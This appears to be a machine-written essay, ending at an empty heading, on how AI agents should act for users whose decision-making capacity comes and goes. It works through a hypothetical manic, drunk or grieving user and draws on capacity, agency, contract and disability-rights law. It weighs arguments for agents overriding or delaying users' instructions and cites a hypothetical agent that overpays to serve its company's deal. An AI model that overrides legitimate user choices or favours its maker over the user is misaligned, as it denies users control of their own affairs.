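# Substituted judgment and best interests for AI agents whose users lose and regain decision-making capacity

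## The problem and the ideas needed to state it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as paying a bill, sending a message or booking a flight. Some users will be drunk, manic, psychotic or in acute distress when they give an agent an instruction, and a day or a month later they may wish the agent had not carried it out. Doctors, guardians and courts faced this problem long before AI agents existed, and they have several standards for deciding on behalf of a person who temporarily or permanently cannot make a decision alone. These standards sometimes conflict, so anyone who builds an agent that can empty a savings account has to choose among them.

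Suppose a user called Dana. She has bipolar disorder, an illness in which episodes of mania (elation, relentless energy, little sleep) and of depression come and go, often with long stretches of ordinary health in between. Her agent has access to her bank account, her email and her calendar. At 3 a.m. one night, sleepless and elated, she orders it to send $18,000 of her savings to a new venture. Another time, drunk, she dictates a message to a former partner. And on the night after a death in the family she tells the agent to resign her job. When well, Dana has said that large payments should wait a night. That remark covers the first instruction and not the other two. (Her diagnosis, for that matter, bears mainly on the first. Drink and grief could put any user where Dana is.)

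### Capacity

Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time, not a general grade of mental health. The *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice* (2007), the government's guidance on the Mental Capacity Act 2005 for England and Wales, gives the invented example of Mrs Arnold, who has dementia. She can find what she wants in a shop and get the right change, but decisions about her investments confuse her even after her son has explained the options. She therefore has capacity to shop but not to decide about her investments. In *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), the UK Supreme Court likewise held that the Act's test is specific to the decision and not to the person, as UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* reports. So at 3 a.m. Dana may well have the capacity to order groceries but not to decide about $18,000.

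*Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) lists four components of decision-making capacity that legal standards generally share. An influential earlier article, *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988), had already set them out. Understanding means grasping the basic facts, which a doctor checks by asking patients to put them in their own words. Appreciation means recognizing that the facts apply to oneself. For example, a patient who lacks it might recite the dangers of an untreated infection and still be sure of being immune. Reasoning means being able to compare the options and give reasons for preferring one. The last component is expressing a choice, and a patient who reverses the choice every few minutes may not meet it.

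Appelbaum writes about medical treatment, but the list applies to money with little change. To decide about the $18,000, Dana has to know that the money will leave her savings and may not come back, see that this could happen to her, with this venture, weigh sending the money against keeping it, and say which she wants. She may do most of this fluently. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) reports that incapacity in mania is mostly associated with a loss of appreciation and insight (awareness of being ill), whereas in general hospital patients it is usually associated with impaired cognitive abilities. A well-argued instruction from Dana is therefore weak evidence that she can make the decision.

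The English test also has four parts. A person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision. Appreciation is not on the list, though "use or weigh" seems to cover part of it. The Code of Practice gives the example of someone with anorexia who understands the consequences of not eating but whose compulsion not to eat may be too strong to ignore. English law also requires that the inability come from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, which can be temporary, such as the effects of alcohol. The Code also mentions manic phases that lead people into debt, and distress after a death. So each of Dana's three nights is a reason to ask whether she has capacity, but isn't enough to settle whether she does.

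A diagnosis does not answer it either. Appelbaum holds that no diagnosis always means incapacity as long as the patient remains conscious. Roughly half of people hospitalized with an acute episode of schizophrenia have an impairment in at least one of the four abilities, compared with 20 to 25% of people admitted with depression, and milder depression may not impair capacity at all. Mania comes close to being an exception. Gergel and Owen cite a study in which 97% of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity to decide about treatment. But those people were ill enough to be hospitalized, and the study was about treatment decisions. Dana is at home deciding about money, and she may be manic or only short of sleep and excited about a business.

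The Code of Practice also bars anyone from inferring incapacity simply from a person's condition, which includes drunkenness. Even lasting brain damage from alcohol doesn't settle whether someone has capacity. *Shades of grey* (2024) identifies only two published judgments in which the Court of Protection, the English court for such cases, expressly considered the capacity of a person with that kind of damage. In both, the judge found that the person could decide about care and where to live.

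A foolish choice does not prove that a person has lost capacity either. Mr Garvey, another invented character in the Code of Practice, has a history of mental health problems and decides to spend £2,000 of his savings on a camper van and travel around Scotland for six months. His nurse fears that his health will suffer without regular support. He knows this, has talked it through, and still wants the break, so the decision is his. Appelbaum discusses a much more serious case, in which a 75-year-old woman refuses to let surgeons amputate her gangrenous foot because she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body intact. She appears depressed and has been growing confused, but if she has the four abilities, her refusal stands. The test concerns how a person reaches a decision, because a test based on the outcome would fail anyone who disagreed with a doctor.

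By that standard, Dana is as free as anyone else to put $18,000 into a bad business. But a decision that is plainly out of character can justify a closer look. In an example from the Code of Practice, an elderly man with early dementia who has always been careful with money spends nearly £300 on fresh fish at the door, and his daughter rightly starts asking questions. In practice, according to Appelbaum, assessors also apply a stricter test when more is at stake. Some commentators object to this sliding scale, but it would explain why an agent might reasonably query a transfer of $18,000 and not one of $18. An adult is still presumed to have capacity, and whether an AI agent could ever gather enough evidence to rebut that presumption is a separate question.

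### When the person will be back

Fluctuating capacity is capacity that a person loses and regains, over hours or over months. Gergel and Owen describe P, a 48-year-old former electrician with bipolar disorder who has been admitted to hospital about twenty times. In remission, he and those who know him consider him "himself", but when manic he is a "different person". During one episode he lost everything in his flat, including the bed. People with mania often regain the capacity to decide about treatment in about a month, and P must then live with any damage the episode did to his home and family.

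Lawmakers mostly had people unlike Dana in mind. Gergel and Owen point out that the usual forms of advance decision-making grew up around the end of life, Alzheimer's disease and brain injury, where capacity does not typically come and go. A guardian who sells the house of a woman with severe dementia will probably never learn what she would have thought of the sale if she had capacity. Dana, however, will read her bank statement and can say afterwards whether she would have wanted the agent to stop the payment. Her answer after one episode can guide the agent in the next. She also has to live with the result, whether the agent sends the money to a hopeless venture or holds it back from one that turns out to have been good.

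Above all, someone can ask her again later. The Code of Practice recommends waiting, where practical, if capacity is likely to improve. The Isle of Man's newer *Capacity Act Code of Practice* lists intoxication among the causes of fluctuating capacity that call for postponing a decision. Appelbaum would, where possible, assess a person twice, at different times, before finding incapacity. According to *Assessing capacity in cases of fluctuating decision making ability*, the Court of Protection has cautioned that waiting suits one-off decisions. That caution doesn't rule out waiting here, because a transfer, a message and a resignation are all one-off decisions.

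It is less obvious how long the agent should wait. A night is enough for drink to wear off, but it may do little for grief, and a manic episode can last weeks longer, so Dana could be just as elated the next day and confirm the payment. Her one-night rule would best suit the drunken message, but it doesn't cover that instruction. Waiting can also decide the matter by default if the venture closes to investors in the morning.

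### The standards

A surrogate is someone who decides for a person without capacity. Under substituted judgment, one of the two main legal standards for surrogates, the surrogate decides as the person would have decided with capacity. Whitton and Frolik (2012), in *Surrogate Decision-Making Standards for Guardians*, distinguish a strict version from an expanded one. Under the strict version, the surrogate can rely only on what the person actually directed or clearly wished, such as "Never sell my classic 1965 Mustang convertible." Under the expanded version, the surrogate can also infer a choice from the person's past conduct and values. An agent could try to apply the strict version to Dana's payment, since she has spoken about large payments. For the message to the former partner, the agent would have to infer her likely choice from her past conduct.

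Under the best interests standard, a surrogate chooses what is best for the person. In the strict form that Whitton and Frolik describe, the surrogate weighs benefits and burdens as a reasonable person in those circumstances would, regardless of what this particular person might have done. Other forms include the person's wishes as one consideration or even a leading one. For instance, under the official comment on an American model statute, guardians should consider the person's values and expressed desires when determining the person's interests. Best interests and substituted judgment can therefore be more similar than their names suggest, depending on the version.

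An advance directive is an instruction that a person gives while they have capacity, for others to follow once they lose it. It may refuse a treatment, state wishes about care, or name someone else to decide. It saves others from guessing what the person would want, but the person gave it without knowing all the facts and might have chosen differently with fuller knowledge. Dana's remark about large payments is a very rough directive. It does not specify what counts as large, or whether she may cancel the rule at 3 a.m. But it applies to every large payment whether she is ill or well, so the agent does not have to work out which she is.

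A Ulysses contract is an arrangement in which a person asks others to override that person's later refusals or requests. The name comes from Book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey*. The goddess Circe warns Ulysses (Odysseus, in Greek) about the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, and tells him how he can hear it and survive. He orders his crew to tie him to the mast, and to tie him tighter if he begs them to let him go. He then stops their ears with wax, and they tie him up. When he hears the song, he wants to go on listening and signals for release. The crew keep rowing, and two of them add more rope. Once the ship is out of earshot, they take out the wax and untie him.

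The story already contains much of what later writers want from such a contract. Ulysses foresees that he will beg to be released and tells the crew in advance to ignore him. The crew cannot hear the song that changes his mind, and they untie him when the danger is over. He also chooses to run the risk, since wax in his own ears would have kept him safe. A Ulysses contract is for a person who is awake, articulate and demanding the opposite of what he agreed to, whereas an ordinary advance directive may apply to a patient who is unconscious and does not object. P would be in Ulysses's position under the psychiatric version he asks for, a self-binding directive that consents in advance to treatment he may refuse in a crisis.

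### Where the standards part

Substituted judgment and best interests can give opposite answers on the same facts. Whitton and Frolik imagine Oliver, who is 85, has moderate dementia and can no longer drive. He used to buy a new car every four years and give the old one to his son. His present car would sell for $20,000. His care costs $72,000 a year and his income is $52,000, so he draws $20,000 a year from savings of $100,000, which will last about five years. A guardian using substituted judgment might well give the son the car, because Oliver always did, while a guardian using strict best interests would sell it, because the price would cover another year's shortfall.

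Some rules try to settle the conflict by ranking the standards. Whitton and Frolik's other example is Esther, who has long made large gifts to protect endangered species. After a stroke, she needs care that her money may not cover if the gifts continue. She could afford both by moving from her home to assisted living. A guardian who puts best interests first might stop the gifts so that she can stay at home, while one who puts substituted judgment first might continue them. The National Guardianship Association, an American professional body, has adopted a standard in between, under which the guardian decides as the person would have unless that would cause substantial harm. Under that rule the gifts could continue, since Esther would still have adequate care.

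The two standards would also lead to different decisions for Dana if, for years while she was well, she had put money into friends' businesses, lost most of it and never minded. An agent that decided as she would when well might then send the $18,000 after the night's wait she asked for, while an agent that decided based on her financial security would not send it. The two agents could also differ over the resignation if Dana had been planning for months to leave a job whose salary she needs.

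There are, then, four positions on what Dana's agent should do:

- It should follow the instruction she is giving now, as agency law would ordinarily expect of someone acting for another.
- It should decide as Dana would decide if she were well.
- It should protect her interests, giving her wishes some weight but not always the last word.
- It should carry out what she laid down beforehand, when she was well, even if tonight she is telling it to do something else.

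## The view that the agent should follow the present instruction

An agent that simply obeyed Dana would treat her as the law treats other adults. The law presumes she has capacity, and she is as free as Mr Garvey was to spend her savings unwisely. If she opened her bank's app at 3 a.m. and typed in the $18,000 herself, the bank might check for fraud, but it wouldn't ask how long she had been awake. It is hard to see why she should have less control over her money because she has an agent do this for her.

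Letting the agent refuse also gives new power over Dana to whoever writes the rule for when it refuses, probably the company that builds it. A manic user can be hard to tell from an excited one, so the rule will sometimes stop people who have capacity, and they will then have to convince a program that they are sane. If the agent counts a diagnosis as evidence of incapacity, Dana made her money harder to reach by mentioning hers. Next time she might say nothing, or send the payment some other way, and then the agent could not even remind her of her one-night rule.

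### The disability-rights argument

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognizes that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the treaty, distinguishes legal capacity from mental capacity, two concepts that are often conflated. Legal capacity is the ability to hold rights and duties and to exercise them, for instance by signing a contract. Mental capacity is a person's decision-making skill, which varies between people and from one situation to another. The Committee found that most of the countries whose reports it had examined took away a person's legal power to make a decision when their decision-making skill seemed impaired, and it holds that Article 12 forbids this.

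The Committee objects to removing legal capacity because of a diagnosis or because a decision looks harmful, a position mostly consistent with the English Code of Practice. But it also rejects the functional approach, which judges people by their decision-making abilities, as the English test and Appelbaum's list both do. It argues that authorities apply this approach in a discriminatory way to disabled people, and that the approach assumes an assessor can accurately judge the inner workings of another mind, then denies a basic right to anyone who fails. The second objection is awkward for anyone who wants an AI agent to judge capacity, since the agent might have little to go on except typed messages.

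The Committee says that best interests is not an acceptable safeguard for adults. It wants to replace that standard with support rather than strict obedience. Support could include clearer information, a trusted helper or advance planning, and all of it should follow the person's "will and preferences". If nobody can practicably determine these after significant efforts, the "best interpretation" of them applies. This fallback resembles the expanded version of substituted judgment.

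Dana, however, is awake and telling the agent what she wants, so the fallback hardly seems to apply to her. The Committee says that states must respect disabled people's decisions at all times, including in a crisis, and that protection from undue influence must leave them free to take risks and make mistakes. Applied to the night of the transfer, that position comes close to requiring the agent to send the money. But the Committee gives no rule for a person whose settled will is to wait a night and whose present preference is to send the money.

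The Committee's remarks on advance directives partly support Dana's rule about large payments and partly count against it. The Committee says that a person should decide when a directive starts and stops applying and write that into the text, and that this should not depend on a finding of incapacity. Dana's rule fits, because it is triggered by an amount of money. But the Committee also describes such planning as a help for times when people may be unable to communicate their wishes, and it requires that anyone be able to end or change a support arrangement at any time. A hold that Dana could not cancel at 3 a.m. would probably fail that requirement.

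In 2018 the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities made its position stricter by changing an "and" to "or" in its description of substitute decision-making regimes. The original text joined three features with "and": the regimes remove a person's legal capacity, even for a single decision; someone else can appoint the decision-maker, even against the person's will; and the decisions rest on the person's supposed objective best interests. An agent that blocked Dana's payment for her own good would arguably fit the revised description, though not the original, because she chose the agent herself.

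All this is the Committee's reading of a treaty that binds states, although the Committee also asks states to stop private parties from interfering with legal capacity. The discrimination argument also doesn't obviously cover someone who is merely drunk or grieving. Where it does apply, it affects every alternative to obeying the present instruction. Delaying large payments overnight only for users with bipolar disorder is the kind of rule the Committee condemns, but the same delay for all users singles nobody out.

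### What agency law requires

Agency law governs people who act for others, such as brokers, lawyers and holders of powers of attorney. The fullest American summary is the Restatement, written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It isn't a statute, but courts often rely on it. *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which an agent agrees to act on behalf of a principal, here Dana, and subject to the principal's control. Section 8.09(2) requires the agent to comply with all lawful instructions, which can include foolish ones. Under section 2.01, the agent's authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wishes at the time of acting, judged by what the principal has communicated. If Dana said one thing last month and clearly says another tonight, tonight's instruction is better evidence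 of what Dana wishes now.

Section 3.04(1) seems to limit this. It gives a person capacity to act as principal only if, when the agent acts, that person would have capacity to take the action personally. So if Dana is too ill at 3 a.m. to make a valid payment herself, she cannot validly have someone else make it then. The test applies when the agent acts, not when she gives the order, so a payment she orders while drunk would pass if the agent makes it at noon, when she is sober and still wants it.

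But section 3.08(1) removes much of that limit. A principal's loss of capacity to do an act ends the agent's authority to do it only once the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found the principal to lack capacity. On each of Dana's three nights, her condition is temporary and no court would have had time to rule on her capacity. On the wording of these sections, a human assistant who could plainly see that she was manic would still have authority to send the money and a duty to do as she asked. The assistant could cite the duty of loyalty in section 8.01 as a reason to pause and ask whether she was sure, but that duty is harder to read as permission to overrule her.

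The rule's history explains some of this gap. According to Meiklejohn's *Incompetent Principals, Competent Third Parties, and the Law of Agency* (1986), traditional theory held that agents should represent only competent people, because the principal must be able to understand and approve what the agent does. Courts often upheld the agents' acts anyway. In *Campbell v. United States*, a father in good health gave his son a full power of attorney in 1965. Eleven years later the father had a cerebral hemorrhage, and the next day the son used his father's money to buy a $200,000 Treasury bond at a substantial discount. The bond was a poor long-term investment, but an estate could use it at face value to pay federal taxes. The father died within a month. The government refused to accept the bond at face value, arguing that the son's authority had ended when his father lost competence. The court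 sided with the estate, which probably saved about $20,000, and stressed that the son could not have known how long the incapacity would last.

That is a sensible reason for letting authority survive a temporary loss of capacity. If it lapsed and revived with the principal's condition, few people would risk dealing with an agent. But Campbell's son was using an old, general authority for a father who had just fallen ill, not carrying out a strange new order from him. Meiklejohn also points out that most of these cases concern deals that agents had already made. When courts were asked in advance whether an agent should go on representing an incompetent principal, they said no. One court upheld an order barring a son from interfering with the property of his 87-year-old father, who had earlier authorized him to run the family business. So the case law supports obeying Dana less firmly than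 the text of section 3.08(1) does.

Dana could try to plan for the gap. Under section 3.08(2), a written instrument can give an agent durable authority, which either begins when the principal loses capacity or continues despite the loss. Nearly every state had passed a statute on durable powers of attorney by the time Meiklejohn wrote, partly because many people found guardianship humiliating, expensive and cumbersome. With such a document, Dana's agent could keep paying her rent through a long episode even if a court had found that she lacked capacity.

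It would do much less to stop her from countermanding the agent. Under section 3.10(1), a principal can end an agent's authority by telling the agent so, whatever they agreed beforehand. The exceptions are for powers that protect someone else, such as a lender with a claim on the principal's property, and for certain shareholder votes. Dana therefore cannot give her agent an irrevocable power for her own protection. The section doesn't specify whether she needs capacity to revoke. If she does, the agent would again have to judge her state of mind.

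Sections 2.01 and 3.10(1) together favor the principal's present wishes, so agency law is a weak way to bind oneself. If Ulysses had relied on agency law alone, his crew would have had to untie him when he signaled. This is a good feature of the law for someone who fears being held to an old instruction, though Dana may see it as a defect.

A human agent has one other option, which is to end the relationship by telling the principal, as section 3.10(1) allows. Agency law therefore requires obedience only from people who are free to leave. A human assistant unwilling to send the $18,000 could quit immediately, and Dana would have to send it herself.

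### Whether the law would undo the damage

A defender of obedience can reply that if Dana really lacked capacity, contract law will let her cancel the contract afterwards. A contract made without capacity is usually voidable, meaning that it stands unless the person who lacked capacity chooses to cancel it. *Contracts* (2024), a jury instruction from Massachusetts, gives two ways to prove incapacity. Under the cognitive test, a mental illness or condition kept the person from understanding the transaction or its consequences. This test can be met even if the other side acted fairly and did not know of the illness. Under the volitional test, the person understood the transaction but could not act reasonably in relation to it, and the other side must have had reason to know of the condition. The condition can be brief under either test, but the person claiming incapacity must prove it with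 medical evidence.

A manic person will often need the volitional test. In *Faber v. Sweet Style Manufacturing Corp* (1963), the New York judge Bernard Meyer wrote that mania affects motivation more than understanding, so manic people would pass a purely cognitive test. Isidore Faber had been frugal and cautious until the late summer of 1961, when he bought three expensive cars and began planning a 400-room hotel. In September he signed a contract to buy vacant land for $51,500, meaning to build a discount drugstore on it. He gave the title company all the correct details, which suggests that he understood the deal. But he also hired laborers to start digging before he owned the land, and about two weeks after signing he was in a mental hospital. Meyer concluded that Faber had signed under the compulsion of his illness, and canceled the contract.

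Faber benefited because the land was still vacant and the sale had not gone through. Under the New York rule that Meyer applied, proof of incompetence is enough to undo the contract if the court can put the other side back where it started. If it can't, the contract stands as long as the deal was fair and the other side did not know of the illness. By that rule, Dana could recover her $18,000 from a venture that still had it, but perhaps not from an honest one that had already spent it on equipment. Claims of mania can also fail. LexPlug's *Fingerhut v. Kralyn Enterprises, Inc*, a summary of a later New York case, reports that a buyer lost because he had a lawyer throughout, the price was fair, and business associates testified that he had seemed rational.

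Acute distress is harder still to prove. In *Sparrow v. Demonico & another* (Duffly, 2012), a woman slurred her words and cried for much of a day of mediation with her sister over the family home. She and her husband authorized their lawyer to settle for $100,000. A trial judge found that she had been mentally incapacitated that day, but the highest court in Massachusetts enforced the settlement because she had no medical evidence and her own testimony showed that she knew what the mediation was about. Dana would probably meet the same difficulty if she tried to undo her resignation, since few people see a doctor on the night after a death in the family.

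Courts have also been wary of letting people escape contracts because they were drunk. The usual rule, according to RVCC's textbook chapter *Persons who are Intoxicated*, is that a contract is voidable if the person was so drunk as to have little awareness of the act and the other side knew it. Authorities have not always agreed on the second condition, according to an older treatise (Chest of Books, *Sec 904 Legal Effect Of Intoxication*). The first condition is demanding, and in a 2018 case over a casino debt, Nevada's Supreme Court asked whether intoxication had "dethroned" the gambler's reason or made him mentally unsound at the time (law firm Allen Matkins, *Drinking May Have Dethroned His Reason And His Gaming Debt*, 2018). An English judge held a man to a £400,000 debt he ran up in 20 minutes at a London casino. The man claimed to have been "blackout drunk", but the casino said he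 was sober enough to drive himself home (GGB News, *'Blackout Drunk' Defense Loses Case for Gambler*).

An obedient agent could weaken these defenses. If Dana telephoned the venture's founder at 3 a.m., the founder would hear how fast she was talking, but a courteous, well-punctuated note from her agent accompanying the money would give no reason for suspicion. The volitional test and the usual rule on drunkenness both depend on what the other side knew or could have noticed, so Dana might be unable to undo the deal because the agent carried out her order so smoothly. There is also no remedy in contract law for the message to her former partner, which she cannot unsend.

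Some disability-rights scholars would narrow the remedy further. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, discusses a proposal by Scott, a law dean, to allow the incapacity defense only for people whom a court had already found incompetent and placed under full guardianship when they made the contract. This is close to the rule in section 3.08(1). It is also consistent, because a law that always respects Dana's choices should presumably hold her to them. But as Scott acknowledges, people who don't meet the criteria could no longer use the defense against harmful or unfair contracts. That would include Dana, and it would have included Faber, who was not under guardianship when he signed.

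### Software is not a legal agent

None of the Restatement's duties bind Dana's software directly. The Restatement's definition of agency requires a second person who consents to act, and Riedl and Desai (2025) observe in *AI Agents and the Law* that software does not agree to anything. Software also can't pay for its mistakes. In one of their examples, a human agent authorized to spend $100 on a delivery spends $150 and has to make up the $50 difference. The prospect of such a loss does not deter a program. Riedl and Desai nonetheless think agency law can inform good practice for AI agents, particularly on loyalty and dealings with third parties.

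If the software is not an agent in law, the natural reading is that Dana makes the payment herself, using the software as a tool. The contract rules then apply to her as if she had typed the transfer, and sections 3.04 to 3.10 serve only as a model for designers. This doesn't settle the argument for obedience, because a tool has no legal duty to obey. Its developer may therefore be free to build in refusals, subject to the contract with the user and any fiduciary duties (duties of loyalty and care) the law might place on developers.

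Riedl and Desai do give a reason for keeping such refusals rare. They worry about an agent that is loyal to the company behind it and not to the user. In their example, the agent finds the same item at $425 and at $450 and buys it at the higher price because its company has a deal with the seller. A power to withhold payments for the user's own good could be abused in a similar way. A company could have its agent question payments to a competitor more often than payments to itself, and Dana would have trouble telling this from concern for her welfare.

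### Dana's three nights

On this view, Dana's agent sends the drunken message and the letter of resignation. Before transferring the $18,000, it may remind her that she wanted large payments to wait a night, in case she has forgotten, and ask whether she wants to drop the rule. It could also tell her how much she would have left. If she says to go ahead, it makes the transfer. The agent can ask these questions and still obey her, as long as it acts on her answer and doesn't keep asking until she gives up.

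The view is hardest to defend if Dana foresaw the episode. Suppose she had emptied her account in two earlier episodes and had written, while well, that large payments must wait overnight even if she later ordered the agent to ignore the rule. At 3 a.m. she gives that order. The agent complies, and by the time she recovers, the venture has legitimately spent the money. A defender could reply that she should have kept her savings out of the agent's reach. But then she would lose its help while she is well, and she might still be able to restore its access during an episode.

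She has made two conflicting choices, so respect for her choices does not decide this case by itself. If the agent follows the later one, it doesn't need to judge her state of mind. That is an advantage over a rule that applies only when she is manic, but not over her own rule, which doesn't require that judgment either.

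## The view that the agent should decide as the person would when well

When two of Dana's choices conflict, a friend would probably ask which is more like her. Substituted judgment requires the agent to ask the same question and do what Dana would decide if she had capacity, even if she is ordering something different tonight. The agent can do this even on matters she never mentioned beforehand.

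### From surplus income to life support

Substituted judgment began in early nineteenth-century English courts that managed the property of people they called lunatics. The courts could spend this property only for the owner's benefit, but some owners had more income than their care cost, and relatives in need. *Clarifying substituted judgement* (Phillips and Wendler, 2014) recounts how judges in *Ex parte Whitbread* (1816) and later cases got around the restriction by asking how the owner would have wanted the money used. *The Substituted Judgment Standard* (Broström, 2007) calls this a legal fiction and reports that the courts wavered over what it meant. Sometimes they asked what "any reasonable lunatic" would have done, and a relative's request then needed little support beyond seeming reasonable. At other times they asked what this particular owner would have done, which required real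 evidence and left less room for abuse. An AI agent that asks what a sensible user would do with $18,000 is applying the first, looser test.

American courts later extended the doctrine to medicine. In 1969 a Kentucky court let surgeons take a kidney from a donor who could not consent, presuming that the donor would have agreed because the transplant would benefit both people. *In Re Quinlan* (1976) concerned Karen Quinlan, who was in a coma and whose doctors declined to withdraw her respirator. The New Jersey Supreme Court asked her guardian and family for their best judgment on whether she would refuse the treatment. The Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law center at Harvard, describes the question as what the patient would want "if miraculously competent". Before the respirator could be withdrawn, her doctors and a hospital ethics committee also had to agree that she had no reasonable possibility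 of returning to a "cognitive, sapient state".

*Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (1977) applied this view to a man who had never been competent. Joseph Saikewicz had a profound intellectual disability, had spent much of his life in an institution, and was dying of leukemia. Most people in his condition choose chemotherapy, but the highest court in Massachusetts wanted the decision he would make if competent, "taking into account the present and future incompetency of the individual". He would feel the pain of treatment without understanding the reason for it, and staff might have to restrain him. The court thought it fair to compare him with people told only that someone would move them to a strange place and hurt them for reasons they could not understand. It upheld the decision to withhold chemotherapy.

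The instruction to take the incapacity into account matters in Dana's case. If she were well and deciding about tonight's transfer, she would know that she had ordered it while manic and that in a month or so she could reconsider the venture with a clearer head. Both facts are reasons to wait, whatever she thinks of the venture.

Two later Massachusetts rulings are closer to Dana's situation. Under *Matter of Guardianship of Roe* (1981), which concerned psychiatric treatment, a preference that someone expressed while competent gets "great weight", unless the person would reconsider it in the changed circumstances. Dana's remark about large payments would therefore count heavily but not be conclusive. The Supreme Judicial Court (1983) held that committing someone to a psychiatric hospital does not show that the person cannot make treatment decisions, and that a judge must determine whether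 they can. Dana's agent would be substituting its judgment at 3 a.m. without such a finding.

The standard is still common in the United States. Toomey (2024) writes in *Love and Liberalism in Surrogate Decision-Making* that someone deciding for a person with dementia will probably have to apply it. England, where the standard originated, no longer uses it for adults who lack capacity. *Mental Capacity Law, Autonomy, and Best Interests* quotes a judge, Baker, who held that a court must consider the person's wishes, feelings, beliefs and values but then decide by the person's best interests, even if the person would have chosen differently.

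### Why the person's values should stay in charge

Phillips and Wendler imagine a patient with Alzheimer's disease on the day before and the day after she loses capacity. On the first day, her doctors follow her decisions even if her family objects strongly. It would be odd if her values stopped mattering on the next day. It would be odder still in Dana's case, because she loses and regains capacity, perhaps several times a year, and has the same values each time she regains it.

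The evidence about her is also unusually good. An agent may have years of her email and bank records, and she may have made her last competent decision only the day before. Whether the agent could use those records to predict her choices accurately is a separate question. Once she regains capacity, she can tell the agent where it went wrong, which Karen Quinlan could not do for her father.

But Dana has not made the choice that someone works out on her behalf, and Broström doubts that the reasons for respecting real choices apply to it. People learn to run their lives by making decisions. They like being in charge, they usually know their own interests best, and they can answer for what they chose. None of these reasons obviously applies when an agent calculates that Dana would have kept her money.

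Phillips and Wendler accept much of this. They distinguish leaving people free to make their own decisions, which is impossible when a patient is unconscious, from letting people's lives follow their own values, which a surrogate can still bring about. That seems right for the unconscious patient. But they expressly set aside patients who object to the surrogate's choice, as Dana does. Extending their defense of the standard to her case requires explaining why her values should ever prevail over her own spoken order.

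### London and Heidari's model

In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) give a formal account of what it takes for an AI system to benefit someone. They describe a way of living as a list, *b*, of things a person is and does, such as working, living independently and reading. What she can achieve depends on her resources *x*, her personal characteristics *c*, the society *s* she lives in and the way *f* she uses what she has, so that *b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*). The set *Q* of all the lists she can achieve represents her freedom.

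She can rank the members of *Q* in more than one way. The considered valuation, *v*, expresses her well-informed idea of a good life. It scores each way of living separately on each of her life goals and never adds the scores together, so it sets no rate at which, for example, gains in her career make up for losses in her family life. The transient valuation, *u*, is any other preference she might act on, such as a strong desire whose implications she has not considered. Choosing by *u* does no harm when the choice is between two pencils. When the choice is momentous and *u* departs from *v*, London and Heidari call choosing by *u* "a breakdown in agency". In those terms, Dana's order at 3 a.m. may express only *u*.

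Her maximal life plans are the ways of living that nothing else within her reach beats on *v*:

M(*Q*, *v*) = { *b* in *Q* : no *b′* in *Q* has *v*(*b′*) ≻ *v*(*b*) }

The sign ≻ means "at least as good for every goal and better for at least one." Suppose Dana has two goals, financial security and backing her friends' businesses, and her options score as follows.

| Option | Security | Backing friends |
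|---|---|---|
| Keep the $18,000 | 8 | 3 |
| Invest $3,000 | 7 | 6 |
| Invest all $18,000 | 2 | 6 |

Investing everything is not maximal, because investing $3,000 does as much for Dana's friends and leaves her more secure. The other two options are both maximal, and the choice between them is hers. But if investing everything scored 7 for backing friends, it would be maximal too, and the agent could no longer say that her order went against her values. The agent's grounds for stepping in would then depend on a one-point difference on a scale Dana has never seen.

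London and Heidari place two limits on any interaction with a person. First, it must leave her at least one way of living above a basic minimum of capabilities such as bodily health and control over her environment. Second, for every maximal plan she had before, it must leave her something at least as good according to *v*. An overnight hold on the transfer would normally meet both limits. But if the venture closes to investors at dawn and investing was among Dana's maximal plans, the hold may breach the second.

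The model was built for simpler cases than hers. It treats *v* as fixed and covers only adults who are competent to make their own decisions. London and Heidari also say they do not intend the model to be turned into code that checks compliance automatically. But they cite substituted judgment in its support, because the wide acceptance of that standard suggests that people want high-stakes decisions to follow *v*.

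### When someone may interfere

In an example they adapt from the philosopher Goldman, two friends are talking on a subway platform. One of them wants the uptown train but is so absorbed in the conversation that he steps onto the downtown one. The other drags him off. He is annoyed until he learns which train it was. London and Heidari hold that such interference is justified if it meets four conditions:

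- **Knowledge:** the person interfering knows what the other would choose after informed reflection on his own values.
- **Ignorance:** the other is unaware of some fact that would lead him to choose it.
- **No chance to inform:** there is no way, in the circumstances, to tell him in time for him to choose for himself.
- **Proportion:** the burden of the interference does not outweigh the risk of leaving him alone.

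The friend on the platform meets all four tests. He would fail the proportion test if he injured the passenger or stopped the whole train from leaving.

London and Heidari's example of an AI system that interferes justifiably is close to Dana's second night. A user knows that when drunk she is likely to want to send messages that go against her own considered values. Before going out, she installs software that blocks them. The software judges whether she is drunk by a proxy, such as failing simple but fiddly arithmetic problems. London and Heidari approve because she set up the block herself against behavior she could foresee, and because it is limited in duration and extent. They don't check the example against their four conditions, and it fits some better than others.

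Blocking the drunk user's message easily meets the knowledge condition, since she has told the software what she wants. It is also proportionate, because waiting until morning does her little harm and she can never unsend the message, although a block that also stopped her from texting for a ride home would be harder to justify. The ignorance condition is harder to meet. The man on the platform had the wrong train, but the drunk user knows whom she is writing to and what the message says. At most she fails to appreciate how she will feel about it tomorrow. The software can also display "You asked me to stop you", and she can read that and still press send.

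On a literal reading, the example fails two of the four conditions, and London and Heidari class interference as unjustified if the person could have been told. The example could pass if "inform" meant giving her information she can use in her present state. But that reading would also allow interference with most manic people, most angry people and many people in love, which is far more than London and Heidari want. The user's earlier permission, rather than the four conditions, seems to justify the block. Dana gave no such permission for messages, so the example supports her agent much less than it first appears to.

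London and Heidari expect justified paternalism to be relatively rare and want designers to minimize it. They consider restricting people objectionable in itself, and they think mistakes are likely to be common because whoever interferes will often be overconfident about what the person values.

### Whether obedience serves the user

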